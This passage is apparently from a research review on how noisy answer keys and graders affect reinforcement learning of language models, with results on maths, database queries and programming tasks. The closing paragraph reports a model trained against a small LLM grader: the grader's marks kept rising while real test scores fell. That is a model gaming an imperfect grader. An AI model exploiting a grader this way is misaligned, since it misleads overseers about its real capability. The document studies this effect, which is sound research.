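In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that models improved at maths even when the answer key contained only incorrect answers. According to Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the reported gains were up to 24% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and accuracy was within 5% of that from training with the correct key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 randomly chosen answers from the supposedly incorrect set, which the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated, and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format.

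Zhu and Kang used language models and a symbolic checker to find and remove 16.4% of the examples. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, its accuracy was 8.5–10% lower than after training on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box.

The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Even on the cleaned set, training on incorrect answers improved the model's accuracy when it had one attempt at each problem. A model can improve through such training, perhaps by learning to present its answers properly, and still do worse than one trained on correct answers. But with several attempts per problem, the model trained on incorrect answers solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

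The hidden correct answers probably explain only part of the disagreement. As Zhu and Kang raised the share of incorrect answers from 10% to 100%, the loss grew from 1.5% to 9.8%. If the loss grew linearly, an answer key that was 16% correct would recover about 1.5 percentage points, but the two reports differ by about 4.

Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7–12.1% lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

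Changing the algorithm helped little. With half of the maths answers incorrect, none of five modified versions of GRPO improved on the original by more than 2% on every benchmark. One of them was a form of forward correction that used the true noise rate.

### Active and inactive noisy labels

J can differ between questions. If the key is wrong on a question, every correct answer fails, so η₊ = 1 and J = −η₋, where η₋ is the share of incorrect answers that match the key. J can't be positive for that question, however accurate the rest of the key is. A correction based on one overall noise rate doesn't identify the questions where this happens.

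*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of noisy label. A label is *inactive* if the model never gives the wrong answer in the key. Every attempt is then marked wrong, so J is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A label is *active* if the model sometimes gives that answer, in which case J is negative and training reinforces the mistake.

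They compared inactive and active labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. For inactive labels, they replaced correct answers with text the model was unlikely to write, and for active labels, with a wrong answer the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

| Wrong labels | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
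|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Before training, the averages were 24.8% in maths and 27.7% in the other subjects. Active labels did more harm at every rate, although the difference in maths was small at 50%. At 90% they left the model worse than before training. This comparison directly tests the idea that a grader does most damage when its errors match the model's own. Zhu and Kang's results also fit that idea, since their incorrect answers came from the model they were training, and its average marks were 149% higher with the incorrect key than with the correct one.

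When Zhu and Kang filled the answer key with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7–27.8% below the untrained model's. This is surprising because the model should rarely have matched those numbers. Accuracy possibly fell because a lucky match has a large effect. In a group of 16 answers, a single pass gets a value of +3.9, while each failure gets only −0.26.

As with mislabelled photographs, the model tends to learn the correct pattern first. Yang and colleagues found that when half of the labels were wrong and active, the model's most common answer became more accurate early in training, even on the wrongly labelled questions. They attribute this to skills learned on the other questions. Their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and was also the most common in earlier passes. It raised average maths accuracy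 from 35.5% to 41.9% when 50% of the labels were wrong and active, but only from 21.7% to 25.1% when 90% were.

Selecting examples with a small loss, the idea behind co-teaching, reduced accuracy to 18.1% with 50% active labels. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that all the answers in a group got the same mark, so the model could learn little from the selected questions. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer, without using any labels, gave 36.9%, slightly better than uncorrected training on an answer key that was half wrong.

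### The model's earlier training

Shao and colleagues' gains came from Qwen models, and later work often failed to reproduce such results with Llama, another family. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested both families on answer keys in which they replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most models did nearly as well as with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models did worse once 50% were replaced, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

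In maths, the Llama model's training scores rose almost equally fast whatever share of the answers in the key was wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the key. A language model used to review the Llama model's reasoning also classified many of its correct answers as not following from that reasoning.

Rahman and colleagues then pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. After that, reinforcement learning improved the model even when 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. Without the extra pretraining, the model made no meaningful gain at this noise rate, whether it was fine-tuned on full reasoning or on final solutions alone. The difference between the model families therefore seems to come at least partly from what the models have already learned. The largest model tested had 8 billion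 parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

### Errors that change at every visit

The smallest losses came from a grader whose mistakes didn't persist. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three unit tests each. They reversed every test result for a group of answers with a fixed probability, drawing again at random each time the model returned to a problem. After training without noise, the model averaged 89.0 out of 100 on 90 held-back problems. Noise rates of up to 20% lowered that score by less than 1 point, 30% lowered it by 2.0 points, and 40% lowered it by 8.4 points.

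The small losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and at 30% from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 0.2. These intervals reflect differences between training runs on the same problems, so they leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 90 problems.

Reversing all the marks in a group reverses the sign of every value in step 3. At a noise rate of 20%, the model gets the right values 80% of the time and their opposites 20% of the time. Before the algorithm limits large updates, the average update is therefore the clean one multiplied by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and this factor is again J. The model saw each problem about 33 times, so the errors had many chances to cancel out, whereas Rad and colleagues' model saw each problem only twice.

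Reversing the marks of individual answers appeared to do more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score averaged 86.4 in two runs, compared with 89.1 for whole groups. If all the answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group still gives them equal marks and causes no update, but reversing one gives a correct answer a lower mark than the rest.

| Experiment | Errors | Same errors at every visit? | Loss compared with clean training |
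|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, maths | Incorrect key for 10% of problems | Yes | 1.5% |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Human mistakes in 62% of examples | Yes | 5.7–12.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen on maths | Model's commonest wrong answer for 30% of problems | Yes | Small |
| Rad and colleagues, programming | 10% of correct and 20% of bad answers | No | 2.2 points |
| Plesner and colleagues, programming | 20% of groups | No | 0.6 points |

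Some of these differences could depend on whether the grader's errors are fixed or redrawn each time it grades an answer. If the grader errs at random 20% of the time, J is 0.6 for every question. If the answer key is wrong for 20% of questions, J is zero or negative for those questions and 1 for the rest, and returning to a question with a wrong key repeats the error. None of the five teams compared fixed and redrawn errors at the same rate on the same model and task, so this explanation remains untested. It can't explain all the differences, because Qwen models trained well despite fixed errors in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

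A language model used as a grader probably makes persistent errors, since it may misjudge the same sort of answer each time. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with one of two Qwen3 models, which predicted whether each program would pass. With the 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1, close to the 90.0 from real tests. With the 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the grader kept giving higher marks. Both graders recognised more than 90% of the programs that passed the tests, but the smaller one's "pass" verdicts were wrong more often. Each grader was used in only one run and marked the answers of the model it was training, so we can't tell from this comparison which errors caused the decline.
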